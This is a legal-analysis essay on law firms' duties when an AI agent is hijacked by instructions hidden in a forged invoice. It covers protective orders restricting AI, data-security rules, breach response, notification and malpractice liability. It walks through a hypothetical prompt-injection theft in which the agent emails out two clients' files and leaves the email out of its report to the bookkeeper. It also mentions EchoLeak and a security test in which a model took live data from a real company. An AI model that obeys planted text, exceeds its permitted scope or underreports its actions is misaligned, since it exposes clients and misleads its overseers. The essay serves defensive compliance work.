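In a lawsuit, each side has to give the other documents it would rather keep private, so law firms hold other people's secrets as well as their clients'. Courts often issue a protective order that limits who may see these documents and for what purpose, and many of these orders now restrict AI tools. On 2 December 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Kansas ruled that a man had violated a protective order by giving an AI agent access to files on his own computer. Data-protection laws also require firms to secure personal information, and regulators have penalised law firms that failed to do so.

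Most of these rules concern outsiders who break in, or what an AI company does with the data it receives. A firm could comply with many of them and still run an agent that an attacker can hijack by hiding instructions in an invoice.

### Why the client's consent is not enough

Suppose Client A's opponent has handed over its customer price list under a protective order, and A's lawyers keep the list in the same matter as the settlement memo. A can agree to let an AI system process A's own papers, but can't give that consent for the opponent.

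Under the form order in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders*, lawyers may disclose a confidential document only to listed groups of people, unless the party that marked it confidential agrees in writing or the court permits it. The order binds the lawyers and their firms directly, so a firm can violate it even when doing what its client wants.

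The list includes providers of litigation services hired specifically for the case. A company that hosts the documents for A's lawsuit qualifies, but the vendor of a firm-wide billing agent probably doesn't. The list also includes counsel's "employees and agents", and the firm could argue that the vendor is an agent in the legal sense. A cautious lawyer would get the opponent's written consent first.

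The form order treats summaries and extracts as copies. If the billing agent summarised the price list in a note to a partner, the same restrictions would apply to the note.

A protective order can also cover AI without mentioning it. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), the existing order banned disclosure in any fashion, apart from listed exceptions. The judge thought sending a document to an AI provider that stored it for its own purposes might already violate that ban. In October, the malpractice insurer Texas Lawyers' Insurance Exchange gave Texas lawyers a similar warning in *Don’t Let AI Violate the Court’s Protective Order* (2026).

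### The terms courts have set

Archie Morgan, who represented himself, was suing his former employer V2X for discrimination. V2X wanted to know which AI tool he had used on its confidential documents and to restrict what he could use in future. Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell rejected both sides' drafts. Morgan's would have allowed any tool in a "secure, closed-circuit environment", which she thought dealt with break-ins but not with the provider's own use of the data. Under her clause, nobody may put confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract does three things:

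- It forbids the provider to store or use inputs to train or improve its model.
- It forbids disclosure to third parties unless the service depends on it, in which case the third party must accept equally protective obligations.
- It lets the user delete all the confidential information on request.

Anyone relying on such a contract must keep written documentation of these protections. Morgan also had to name the tool he used, because he hadn't shown that the name would reveal his legal strategy. Braswell acknowledged that her clause would rule out most free and cheap products and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage. Small firms that can only get a vendor's standard terms face a milder version of the same problem.

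Five days earlier, Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas had gone further in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, a pollution case. The existing order already limited confidential documents to "closed" AI tools, which are secure and don't train on users' data for anyone else's benefit. Mitchell extended the limit to everything the parties exchanged, confidential or not.

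The residents suing the chemical companies objected that they could lawfully post the non-confidential documents on a website, so an AI tool could hardly do more harm. They also objected that the companies had offered no expert evidence of the danger. Mitchell answered that nobody can effectively retrieve data from a tool that has learned from it, and that the residents had never addressed this. She also relied on European privacy law and on the chemical industry's status as critical infrastructure. Her point about retrieval is persuasive for a privileged document that one side produced by mistake, but less so for a document that anyone may publish, since nobody can reliably retrieve that from the internet either. In *A New eDiscovery Frontier*, Favro expects the reach of *Jeffries* to depend on the kind of data in each case.

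Courts have also approved terms that the parties negotiated themselves, which are weaker evidence of what a judge would impose but are often more detailed. *A.I. Protective Order—Again* (Berman, 2026) reprints terms from two New York orders of 15 June. In *Orechovesky v. BNY*, an AI tool had to separate data by user, matter and organisation, encrypt it, purge it on a schedule and track all access. Its provider had to undergo regular penetration tests, in which outside specialists try to break in. In *Pujas v. BDO*, the tool had to be a business-grade product that the party or its lawyers had licensed under a contract that required confidentiality and prohibited training. The order's restrictions apply even to anonymised documents, so replacing names with pseudonyms would not free a lawyer from them.

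These conditions would only partly protect against a planted document. Separation by matter would have protected Client B in the invoice example, and a record of access would have helped the firm trace the theft. But the parties in *Orechovesky* also let the plaintiff's lawyers use Google's Gemini assistant in their email, on the sole condition that nobody used the other side's data for training. An email assistant reads messages from strangers, and EchoLeak exploited this in Microsoft's product. Penetration tests might expose such a weakness, but only if the testers try planted instructions as well as conventional break-ins.

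*Velez v. OnePlus*, decided the next day in the same court, distinguishes public AI systems from closed ones. Nelson Mullins' *Consider Secure or Closed AI Systems* (2026) lists self-hosted models among the permitted systems. Running a model on the firm's own server keeps documents away from an AI company, but the model can still follow a hidden instruction as readily as any other model.

Some courts have been stricter. Law360's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language* describes a July 2025 Minnesota order that banned uploading confidential data to any generative AI platform. Favro notes that the Michigan court in *Warner*, which later protected an employment plaintiff's ChatGPT records, had barred protected documents from "any AI platform". A lawyer under such an order would violate it even by using a more secure AI product.

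In *Litton v. Roblox*, a California magistrate judge declined to add an AI clause, ruling that the judge's own standing order for civil cases already covered the subject. That order requires people who use AI to obey any protective order and keep records that prove it, such as their prompts. EDRM's *Unicorn Rejects A.I. Protective/Confidentiality Order* (2026) objects that the standing order mainly concerns documents prepared for court, not what lawyers do with an opponent's files in their own office. The judge left the parties free to ask again later in the case, so the ruling doesn't give lawyers permission to use any tool they like.

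Criminal cases may involve an extra step. In *U.S. v. Hoskins*, which EDRM also quotes, defence lawyers in Illinois must notify the government of any AI tool and wait for an acknowledgement before using it on the government's material. The definition of an AI tool covers AI-assisted software "whether cloud-based or otherwise". A defence firm that had connected an agent to all its files would have to disconnect it from that case until the government replied.

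### Access to a folder can count as submission

Most protective orders use verbs like "upload" and "submit", which suit a chatbot better than an agent. A firm gives a billing agent permission to search documents where they are already stored, so nobody uploads them.

Alan Tillman relied on this difference in *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a trademark case in which he represented himself. At the end of 2025, the Kansas court added an optional AI paragraph to its form order (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). Under that paragraph, anyone who submits confidential information to an AI tool must be able to delete it when the case ends, keep it from unauthorised people and use a secure environment. Airbnb and Tillman agreed to a stricter version that required a party to certify each safeguard in writing before submitting such information.

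Tillman did not certify anything. He kept Airbnb's confidential files on his own hard drive and gave Codex, an AI agent tied to his ChatGPT account, access to the folder through a workspace. He argued that he had not uploaded anything. Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland had told him in September that she could not see how giving Codex access to all the documents was "not submitting the documents", and she ruled against him in December.

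By that reasoning, the firm in the invoice example would have submitted the opponent's price list when it connected its billing agent, before any hostile invoice arrived. If the order required prior certification, the firm would already have violated it.

But *Tillman* involved more than access, because Tillman conceded that the program had reviewed an expert's report. Wieland also noted that Tillman's conduct would have met Tillman's own proposed definition of submission, which required the program to intentionally select, retrieve, index or review a document. A firm whose agent could open a file but never did could still try to distinguish the case. Either party may ask the district judge to review the ruling, and other courts don't have to follow it.

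Robinson points out that Tillman could delete his own folder and the agent's saved output, but said he couldn't certify what happened in the provider's backup systems. A law firm can't honestly certify that either unless its contract with the vendor covers backups.

Wieland permanently barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, ordered him to move the files to where his tools couldn't access them, and awarded Airbnb its expenses for the sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the whole case or strike his AI-assisted filings. A ban like this could hurt a law firm more than the expenses, because its lawyers might have to read thousands of documents by hand while the other side used software.

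None of these cases involved a theft. If a hijacked agent emailed the price list to a stranger, a second question under the Kansas form would be whether the firm had made reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure, as the form requires. The firm would make much the same arguments as under Model Rule 1.6(c), but to a judge who can impose sanctions during the lawsuit, at the request of an opponent with a strong incentive to seek them.

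### Data-security law

Confidentiality rules protect information because of whose lawyer holds it. Data-security laws protect particular kinds of information, and sometimes only in particular hands.

The federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, may apply to Client B's medical records. It binds hospitals, insurers and their "business associates", which include law firms that receive patient information to do legal work for them. HIPAA doesn't govern the firm if B is a patient who gave her own records to her lawyer, but it would if B were a hospital defending a malpractice claim. The firm would then have to assess the risks to electronic records, control access to them, keep audit trails and generally use no more information than the task needs. An AI vendor that handled the records for the firm would need a HIPAA contract as well. It would be hard for the firm to meet these requirements if its billing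 agent could open patients' charts.

State laws can apply no matter what kind of client B is. New York requires any business that holds state residents' private information on computers to maintain reasonable safeguards, and since March 2025 that information has included medical details. The statute's examples include assessing risks, choosing capable service providers, and binding those providers by contract. A small business may match its safeguards to its size and the sensitivity of the data, which helps a ten-lawyer firm, but not much when the data is medical.

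Massachusetts has more specific regulations, which require a written security programme and limit access to people who need the information for their jobs. They cover names combined with Social Security, driver's licence or financial account numbers. B's records would be covered if they contained one of those numbers, as old medical bills sometimes do. A's settlement memo might fall outside both states' laws, even though A could lose the lawsuit if it were stolen.

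Regulated clients also pass their duties on to their lawyers. Federal rules require many non-bank lenders and other financial businesses to choose service providers that can protect customer information, require that protection by contract, and reassess the providers periodically. New York's financial regulator requires banks and insurers to set security standards for outside providers, including rules on access and encryption. A law firm that receives customer files from such a client counts as a service provider under these rules. If the contract requires approval for subcontractors, connecting an AI vendor to the files without it could breach the contract, even if the vendor is secure.

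Corporate clients write similar terms into their guidelines for outside lawyers. The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents companies' in-house lawyers, published model security controls for such guidelines in 2017. A client can also forbid AI on its matters or require permission for each tool. These terms are hard to apply to a firm-wide agent, because the firm must enforce different clients' instructions through one set of permissions.

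### What regulators have punished

Three penalties show what regulators have considered inadequate at law firms. None of the attacks involved an AI agent.

| Firm and regulator | What went wrong | What the attackers reached | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidell, Pittoni, Murphy & Bach; New York Attorney General, 2023 | The firm was months late in repairing a known flaw in its email server | Information on about 115,000 hospital patients | $200,000 |
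| Tuckers Solicitors; UK Information Commissioner, 2022 | No second login check for remote access, a five-month delay in a software repair, unencrypted archives | 972,191 files encrypted by the attackers; 60 court bundles stolen and published | £98,000 |
| DPP Law; UK Information Commissioner, 2025 | A rarely used administrator account had no second login check | More than 32 gigabytes of data, some of it later published on the dark web | £60,000 |

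Heidell Pittoni agreed to pay in a settlement, so no court tested the Attorney General's findings. Tuckers does not appear to have appealed. DPP disputed the findings against it and said it would appeal, so its penalty is better evidence of how the Commissioner interprets the law than of what the law requires.

Making every repair on the Commissioner's list would have done little to protect the two documents the firm lost in the invoice example. A second login check stops a criminal who has guessed a password, but the billing agent had already logged in properly. Encryption protects files on a stolen disk, but the document system decrypts them for any user with permission, including the agent.

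The New York Attorney General also faulted Heidell Pittoni for failing to assess its risks regularly and for keeping more data than it needed. Both criticisms would apply to a firm that never considered what malicious instructions in an invoice could make its agent do. DPP's administrator account was dangerous because it was powerful and few people monitored it. The same is true of an agent that works overnight with access to every matter.

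The Commissioner compared Tuckers' security with published standards, including a government-backed scheme whose assessment the firm had failed the year before the attack. A regulator investigating a hijacked agent could use the Five Eyes guidance of May 2026 in the same way. The guidance advises against giving agents broad access to sensitive data, so a firm that had done so would find it hard to justify.

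### Professional regulators in Britain and Europe

British and European lawyers face penalties for breaching data-protection duties, but they have less professional guidance on AI agents than lawyers in California or Alabama. *Agents of change* (Martin, 2026) reported in June that regulators, including the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) for England and Wales, were only beginning to deal with agents.

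In May 2025, the SRA took a position on autonomy when it authorised Garfield.Law, a firm built around an AI system that pursues small debts. It said the system would take a step only with the client's approval and that named solicitors would remain accountable for its work. The decision applied only to that firm. It also relied on approval by the client, who can judge whether to send a demand for payment but is poorly placed to notice that the system has attached somebody else's file.

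In October 2025, the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe issued a guide that applies lawyers' existing duties, such as confidentiality and competence, to generative AI. European data-protection law is more specific about vendors. A firm that has an outside company process personal data needs a written contract with that company and must use security appropriate to the risk. The security requirement could cover prompt injection without naming it, much as the Commissioner applied it to an unpatched server.

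### Controls that more than one authority requires

The table compares the protective orders and data-security rules with the State Bar of California's guidance on agents. No firm would face every requirement in it.

| Control | Protective orders | Data-security rules | State Bar of California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what the tool can reach | Separation by user and matter in *Orechovesky* | HIPAA, Massachusetts | Yes |
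| Assess the tool before use | Written certification in *Tillman* | HIPAA, New York | Yes |
| Bind the vendor by contract | *Morgan*, *Pujas* | HIPAA, New York, European law | Lawyers may need to read the terms |
| Record or monitor access | *Orechovesky*, Kansas form | HIPAA | Yes |
| Delete data afterwards | *Morgan*, Kansas form | New York | Not a specific rule for agents |
| Have a person review what the agent sends out | No | No | Yes |

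A small firm should probably start by limiting which records each agent can access, since courts, data regulators and the State Bar all care about access, and limiting it would have kept B's records from being stolen. It also makes the other duties easier. If a billing agent can open only billing records, the firm has no opponent's price list to certify for that agent, no patient charts to audit and fewer clients' instructions to reconcile.

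Unlike the other safeguards, human review of outgoing messages is not specifically required by any of the protective orders or data-security rules above, even though it could have stopped the invoice theft at the last moment.

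## What must a firm do after client files have left?

A firm that learns of a leak must stop it, find out what was taken, and promptly tell the current clients whose information was involved. These duties apply even if the firm took every reasonable precaution. Breach laws, court orders, contracts and insurance policies require other notices, some within days. If an agent caused the leak, the firm has another reason to act quickly, because the best evidence may be on the servers of a vendor that deletes it on a schedule.

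Suppose that three weeks after the agent in the invoice example emailed out two clients' files, the lawyer for Client A's opponent phones the firm to say that she has received a copy of A's settlement memo in the post. The firm now knows that the memo got out, but it doesn't yet know about the invoice, the agent's email or the leak of Client B's medical records.

### What Opinion 483 requires

The main American authority is the American Bar Association ethics committee's *Lawyers’ Obligations After an Electronic Data Breach or Cyberattack* (2018), usually called Formal Opinion 483. It defines a data breach as an event that compromises or destroys material client information, or that seriously impairs a lawyer's ability to do the client's work. An agent that deleted a client's file would therefore cause a breach even if nothing left the firm.

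Lawyers' first duty, even before they discover a breach, is to make reasonable efforts to monitor their systems and vendors, since otherwise they would notice one only by luck. Failing to spot a breach immediately is not automatically a violation, because criminals can hide their tracks from careful people. The committee sees a potential violation when a lawyer makes no reasonable effort to prevent or detect an intrusion and that failure causes the breach. If the firm in the example had read the agent's log the next morning, it could not have brought the memo back, but A would have had three more weeks to respond.

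Victims often learn of an intrusion from an outsider. *When AI agents go rogue and breach security* (Martin, 2026) describes a security test in which an Anthropic model mistook a real company for its practice target and took several hundred rows of live data. Neither Anthropic nor the company noticed for three months, and the company found out only when Anthropic told it.

Lawyers who detect or suspect a breach must act promptly to stop it and limit the damage, then make reasonable efforts to find out what happened. The committee recommends writing a response plan in advance. It also suggests that the solution may sometimes be to stop using technology for the task. A ten-lawyer firm might well consider this for its invoices.

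### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

Opinion 483 leaves the technical steps to each firm, and bar authorities do not appear to have published detailed steps for responding to a hijacked agent. A firm can infer most of them from how agents work.

The firm should cut off the agent's access without erasing anything. An agent often holds its own credentials for the mailbox and the document system, and these may keep working after the bookkeeper changes her password, so the firm has to revoke each one. It should also move the invoice out of the billing inbox, because a restarted agent could read it and obey it again. Uninstalling the agent or deleting the invoice would be a mistake, since the firm needs to keep:

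- the invoice as it arrived, with its hidden text, and the email that carried it
- everything the model received, including its standing instructions, the user's request and the documents it retrieved
- the agent's complete log
- the agent's permissions and the version of the model at the time, recorded before anyone changes the settings

The vendor may hold much of this evidence and may soon delete it, because quick deletion is normally desirable and some protective orders require it. The firm should therefore ask the vendor in writing on the first day to suspend deletion. If a court order requires the deletion, the firm needs the court's permission to keep the data. A firm that expects a client to sue also has a legal duty to preserve relevant evidence.

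A log is more reliable evidence of what the agent did than the agent's own account. That account would be text generated after the fact, and the agent in the example had already left the email out of its summary to the bookkeeper. Feeding the invoice to an isolated copy of the agent is more informative than asking it, but a model may respond differently on a second run, so failing to reproduce the theft does little to rule out the invoice as the cause.

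In this case the firm would first learn about B from the document system's log, which would show that the billing agent opened A's memo and B's records during the same job. The firm then has to search everything else the agent could read for the same hidden text, sender and outside address, because the attacker may have sent several invoices, or the agent may have copied the planted text into notes it consults on later jobs.

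Planted text can also make an agent delete records, so the investigators should compare the agent's log with records it could not alter, such as those kept by the mail server, the backup system and the firm's network. Network records may also reveal data that left in a web request instead of an email. The investigators should also check whether the agent asked clients for more documents.

### Telling clients

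The ABA committee bases the duty to notify clients on Rule 1.4, which requires lawyers to communicate with them. A lawyer must notify a current client if a breach involved, or was substantially likely to have involved, material information about that client. The lawyer must tell the client that someone accessed the information without authorisation, or that the firm reasonably suspects this, and how much was exposed, as far as the firm can tell. The lawyer must then keep the client informed of important developments in the investigation.

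The New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2024-3* (2024) interprets "promptly" as the earliest point at which the lawyer has enough information to determine whether and how the incident may have affected the client. The notice should also come early enough for the client to protect itself, where that is reasonable. A lawyer may investigate first, but A's lawyer already has enough information after the phone call. A could make a settlement offer that afternoon, believing that its opponent doesn't know its terms. The firm should tell B as soon as the log shows that her records were taken too.

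The New York committee is stricter than the ABA about information from a client's current matter. The lawyer must always tell the client about the leak, even if the information is immaterial. The committee is more lenient about information from an earlier matter for the same client, where Rule 1.4 requires notice only if the leak could affect a current matter. A divorce lawyer who loses the file from a client's earlier drunk-driving case may therefore have no duty under Rule 1.4 to tell the client, even if the leak would damage the client's reputation.

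Former clients get less protection. If B's matter had closed last year, the ABA committee would not require the firm to tell her as a matter of ethics, because no rule expressly requires it. Mattson (2021), in *Lawyers May Need to Inform Former Clients of Data Breaches*, explains that Maine's ethics commission accepted the ABA's analysis for current clients but thought that Maine's own rules extended the duty to former ones. The ABA's reading follows the text, but the result is odd, because a thief can do the same harm with B's records whether or not her file is closed. Breach statutes would often require the firm to notify B anyway, but they would do much less for a former client whose stolen file contained a business plan.

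### When the logs are missing

Suppose the firm's agent could search all 300 of its open matters, and the firm never kept a log of what the agent opened. The firm knows that A's memo got out, but can't establish what else did.

Under Opinion 483, a reasonable suspicion that someone accessed material information is enough to require notice, and a lawyer who has tried and failed to establish the extent of a breach must tell the client so. The agent may not have opened every file it could access, so the firm need not assume that all 300 files left, but it needs evidence for any narrower conclusion. If the mail server shows that the agent sent one message with two attachments that night, and the network records show no unusual web requests, the firm could reasonably limit its notices to A and B. Without those records, it has little basis for telling the other clients that their files are safe,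 and it would be prudent to warn every client whose file the agent could open.

A firm that keeps no log of what its tools did might have to write to clients, "Our billing program may have sent your documents to a criminal, and we can't tell." That letter would be alarming and not very informative, and avoiding it is probably the best commercial argument for keeping a log. Martin recommends deciding in advance how long to keep these records.

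### The other clocks

The ABA committee warns that a firm can satisfy the ethics rules without satisfying breach-notification law, and vice versa. All fifty states have such laws, and they cover anyone whose personal information meets the statutory definition, including people who were never the firm's clients.

Since 1 January 2026, California has required businesses to notify affected residents within 30 calendar days of discovering a breach, one of the shorter deadlines. A business may take longer to meet the needs of law enforcement or to determine the scope of the breach and restore its systems. A business that holds someone else's data must notify the owner, who then has 30 days to notify individuals, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025). If B were a hospital, the firm would probably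 notify the hospital, which would notify its patients.

The firm must send the notice even if it thinks misuse is unlikely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California* lists no minimum risk of harm for notification, and adds that a business must notify the state if it notifies more than 500 residents. Pillsbury's *California data breach notification requirements* lists five other states with a 30-day deadline, including New York and Florida. Thirty more have a standard like California's old one, which required notice without unreasonable delay.

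The UK deadline is much shorter. The Law Society's *Dark web data leak* explains that a firm must report a breach to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) within 72 hours of discovering it if the breach puts people's rights and freedoms at risk. The firm can report what it knows and add details later. DPP Law, the English firm fined £60,000, took 43 days to report its breach. According to the ICO's *Law firm fined £60,000 following cyber attack* (2025), DPP did not think losing access to its files counted as a personal data breach. It learned that attackers had also stolen data only when the National Crime Agency found client information on the dark web. Losing access to personal data can itself be a breach, so a firm whose agent has deleted or locked personal records may have to report it.

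European Union law also sets a 72-hour limit, which may change. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, wants longer deadlines and a review of which breaches organisations must report. But according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the European Parliament had not settled its position when the Council announced its own in October. Firms therefore still have to meet the existing deadline.

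| Notice to | Deadline | A's settlement memo | B's medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current clients, under Rule 1.4 | As soon as the firm can tell whether and how the leak affects them | Required | Required |
| California residents, if state law applies | 30 days, with limited exceptions | Probably not required | Required if B lives there |
| The ICO, if UK law applies | 72 hours | Required if the leak puts people named in the memo at risk | Almost certainly required |
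| Insurers | Set by the policy | Usually required | Usually required |

A firm that worked only from a list of statutory deadlines might call B first and A much later, because A's memo may not trigger any breach statute.

A client's engagement terms may set another deadline, sometimes a shorter one. The New York committee advises firms to read such terms carefully before agreeing to them, because a firm cannot promise to reveal other clients' confidential information after an incident. Insurance policies also have notice conditions, and late notice can put cover at risk, so the firm should notify both its malpractice and cyber insurers without waiting to learn which policy applies.

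If the agent also sent out the price list that A's opponent had produced under a protective order, the terms of that order would determine whom the firm must notify and how fast. Opinion 483 does not cover duties to third parties like the opponent. If the order doesn't cover this either, the safest course is to tell the opponent promptly in writing and to go to the judge if the two sides can't agree on a remedy. The firm should speak to A before notifying the opponent, because the notice may also reveal that A's own papers have leaked.

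### Getting the memo back

The New York committee compares a cyber theft to leaving a box of client papers in a taxi, where the lawyer has to make reasonable efforts to get the box back. For A's memo, this means writing to the opponent's lawyer on the day she calls. The letter should assert privilege and work-product protection, and ask her to stop reading, return or destroy every copy, and explain how the memo reached her and who else has seen it. A prompt letter also helps A keep its privilege, since many courts consider how quickly the holder acted.

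Writing to the thief's address is unlikely to achieve much. The company hosting the mailbox may be able to suspend it and preserve its contents, and the police may be able to help. Neither committee thinks lawyers have an ethical duty to report a theft to the police, and a report can hurt clients. The New York committee cites a 2023 case in which a court ordered the law firm Covington & Burling to give the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, the names of seven clients affected by a cyberattack. The agency wanted to know whether any of them had failed to make required disclosures about the attack. A firm can usually report the malicious invoice and the outside address without naming A or B. If it wants to disclose more without consent, the ABA committee says the firm should consider whether the client would object or be harmed, and whether the report would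 help stop the breach or recover the files.

### Advising a client about the firm's own mistake

Telling A only that a criminal stole the memo may be accurate but incomplete, because the firm had let a billing agent open every client's file. A lawyer must tell a current client about a material error. The Minnesota Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board's *Disclosing errors* quotes the ABA's test, under which an error is material if a disinterested lawyer would think it reasonably likely to harm the client, or likely to make a reasonable client consider leaving. The firm's error seems to meet both parts of the test. The ABA committee also notes in Opinion 483 that inadequate disclosure can amount to deceit by silence.

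The firm then has a conflict of interest. Under Rule 1.7, a lawyer generally may not represent a client if there is a significant risk that the lawyer's own interests will affect the advice. The New York committee gives the example of a client who asks whether it must notify anyone of the breach, which the lawyer would rather keep quiet. The lawyer can advise on this only if the lawyer reasonably believes the advice will be competent and diligent, and the client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing.

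To keep its privilege, A may need to prove that the firm took reasonable precautions, but a malpractice claim would require A to prove the opposite. If the firm argued the privilege motion, it would also be defending itself, and its lawyers might have to testify about the agent's settings. The firm may also be tempted to recommend a quick settlement that hides how much the leak harmed A. For the privilege dispute and any claim against the firm, A should have an independent lawyer, even if the firm continues to handle the rest of the lawsuit.

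### Who gets to read the investigation report?

The firm will probably want to keep the findings of its investigation from A. The law firm Clark Hill tried this and failed. Hackers attacked it in September 2017, and confidential information about its client Guo Wengui became public. Guo sued, and after a 2020 ruling let the suit proceed, he asked for the forensic reports on the attack.

Clark Hill argued that it had run two investigations, one by its usual security company, eSentire, to keep the business running, and another by the consultants Duff & Phelps, whom its outside lawyers had hired separately to help them prepare for litigation. The firm therefore claimed both privilege and work-product protection for the Duff & Phelps report. In *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill, PLC* (2021), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both claims and ordered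 the firm to produce the report.

To decide whether the report was work product, Boasberg asked whether the firm would have produced a substantially similar document without the prospect of a lawsuit. He thought it would have, since any law firm needs to know how a breach happened to prevent another. He found little evidence of a second investigation. eSentire had produced no comparable findings, and Clark Hill had said in sworn answers that its understanding of the attack came solely from its outside lawyers and their consultants. The firm had also shared the report with some of its leaders, its IT staff and the FBI.

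Although Clark Hill hired the consultants through a law firm, its privilege claim failed because it had really wanted their cybersecurity expertise rather than legal advice. Their report contained pages of recommendations for improving security.

Boasberg also ordered Clark Hill to produce information about how the attack affected its other clients, with their identities redacted where appropriate. He reasoned that the scope of the attack was relevant to whether the firm's security had been reasonable. If A sued over the invoice theft, the fact that the same agent had sent out B's medical records would be relevant for the same reason, and A could probably obtain evidence of it without learning B's name.

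Under the ruling, a firm may still be able to withhold some investigation reports from clients. Boasberg distinguished a case about the retailer Target, which had run an ordinary investigation and disclosed the results while a separate team worked for its lawyers. He also distinguished a case about the credit bureau Experian, which had kept the full report from its own incident response team. A firm that wants similar protection needs to run two real investigations from the start. The ordinary one should produce its own written account of how the invoice hijacked the agent, which files left and what to repair. The lawyers' consultants should address only what the lawyers need to know to give legal advice, and their report should stay with the lawyers.

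A ten-lawyer firm may be unable to afford two investigations, and the benefit of running both is limited because the firm has to tell A and B what happened anyway. The firm would probably do better to commission one factual report, written on the assumption that A's new lawyers will read it, and to get separate advice about liability from its own counsel.

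## Who bears the loss after client files are stolen?

The law firm and its insurers will probably pay most of a client's losses from a theft through a hijacked AI agent, if the client can prove those losses. Otherwise, the client bears them alone. The attacker is usually unknown, and the AI vendor's contract will often limit its liability to a small part of the damage. No court appears to have decided a claim over this kind of theft, so the best guide is a lawsuit against a law firm over an ordinary hack.

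In the invoice example, a forged bill led the firm's agent to email out Client A's settlement memo and Client B's medical records. Suppose A then settles its lawsuit for $400,000, the minimum acceptable amount listed in the memo. A believes it would have received $2.4 million if its opponent hadn't seen the memo, so it wants $2 million from the firm. All figures in this example are invented.

### The claims against Clark Hill

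Before Guo Wengui's suit against the law firm Clark Hill led to the ruling on the firm's investigation report, it had to survive a motion to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

Guo, a Chinese dissident, had hired the firm, which had about 650 lawyers, to help him apply for asylum. By his account, he warned the lawyers to expect sophisticated cyberattacks, and they agreed to take special precautions, such as keeping his information off the firm's server. They put it on the server anyway. In September 2017 someone broke in, took his asylum application and passport details, and published them on social media. Both sides presumed that the Chinese government was responsible. A week later the firm dropped him as a client. The Law for Lawyers Today put his claim at $50 million.

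In February 2020, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let Guo pursue claims for malpractice, breach of fiduciary duty and breach of contract over the firm's handling of his information. Boasberg dismissed the parts of those claims that attacked the firm's withdrawal, because Guo had not shown that the withdrawal harmed him or identified a contract term that it broke. He also rejected punitive damages, because Guo's allegations suggested that the firm had been careless or incompetent but not malicious, and Guo did not claim that it had left its server vulnerable on purpose.

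The ruling helps Client A less than it first appears to. Boasberg relied heavily on the promises Guo said the firm had made to win his business, and he declined to decide whether failing to stop a foreseeable attack would be enough by itself. The firm in the invoice example made no special promises to Client A about its computers.

### Malpractice: was the firm careless?

Under the law Boasberg applied, a client suing for malpractice must show that the defendant was the client's lawyer, that the lawyer breached a reasonable duty, and that the breach caused the client's loss. Other states use much the same elements. A can easily prove the first element. Expert witnesses would usually address the second by telling the jury what a careful firm would have done with a billing agent.

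A breach of the ethics rule on reasonable efforts would help A, but under the Model Rules it is only evidence of carelessness. Boasberg wrote that breaking a conduct rule could "potentially" create liability for malpractice. A bar opinion is even weaker evidence because it is a committee's advice about what a rule means. It is most useful for showing what lawyers had been told by a particular date. California's May 2026 guidance, which warns against letting agents send out client information without human review, would carry far more weight against a California firm whose agent was hijacked that autumn than against an Ohio firm whose agent was hijacked in 2025. The defence can also use bar guidance, such as the Alabama State Bar's checklist, which doesn't mention planted instructions.

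Law firms' alerts to their clients would also be cited. In July 2026, Bush and Gray warned in *Prompt Injection Hacking* that lawyers who use AI tools without safeguards against planted text may be failing in their duties of competence and supervision. Shumaker's *9 Insidious Ways that AI Agents Increase Your Risk* predicts the allegation A would make, that a business gave an agent broad access without adequate testing, monitoring or controls.

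The firm might argue that lawyers are not liable for honest mistakes of professional judgment. That protection makes sense for a lawyer who chose one reasonable argument over another and lost, but it is hard to apply to a billing program's permissions, because setting them involves no legal judgment.

### Malpractice: who caused the loss?

The firm will also argue that a criminal caused A's loss. A stranger's crime can relieve a careless party of liability, but usually not if the crime was foreseeable. Boasberg cited decisions under which a company can have a duty to guard against hacking that it had reason to anticipate. The firm's argument should therefore fail, since letting an agent read strangers' invoices, search every file and send email is careless precisely because somebody might exploit it. If the exploit excused the firm, nobody could be liable for leaving an agent open to one.

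Foreseeability is getting easier to prove. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that courts and regulators will demand more precautions as people come to see agent incidents as foreseeable. That article concerns agents that misbehaved without an attacker's help. The public disclosure of EchoLeak, the 2025 attack that used a single email to take data from Microsoft's assistant, gives A better evidence that an attack through planted instructions was foreseeable.

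A's hardest task is to prove to a jury that it would have got more money from the negotiation if the memo hadn't been stolen. The opponent may testify that it would never have paid more than $400,000. The memo itself will also help the firm, because it records A's own lawyer's view of the weak points in A's case, and a client who sues its lawyer generally can't keep such a document out of evidence by claiming privilege.

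Timing could save the claim. If the opponent had offered $1.5 million in writing and withdrew the offer the day after the memo arrived, a jury could easily conclude that the memo was the reason. Without such evidence, A would depend on experts who compare its case with similar ones, and on whatever it can learn about how much the opponent was prepared to pay. The opponent will claim that much of that information is privileged.

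In American courts, the standard of proof makes the result all or nothing. A jury that thinks it 60% likely that A would have got the extra $2 million will normally award all of it, while one that thinks it 40% likely will award nothing. In England, since the Court of Appeal decided *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a client whose loss depends on what someone else would have done can recover for a lost chance if the chance was real and substantial. If A had a 40% chance of getting the $2 million, an English court would award $800,000.

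If A knew about the leak before settling, the firm can also argue that A could have refused the $400,000 and asked the judge to disqualify the opponent's lawyers. But if A didn't know because the firm was slow to tell it, that argument fails and the delay is a second act of carelessness by the firm.

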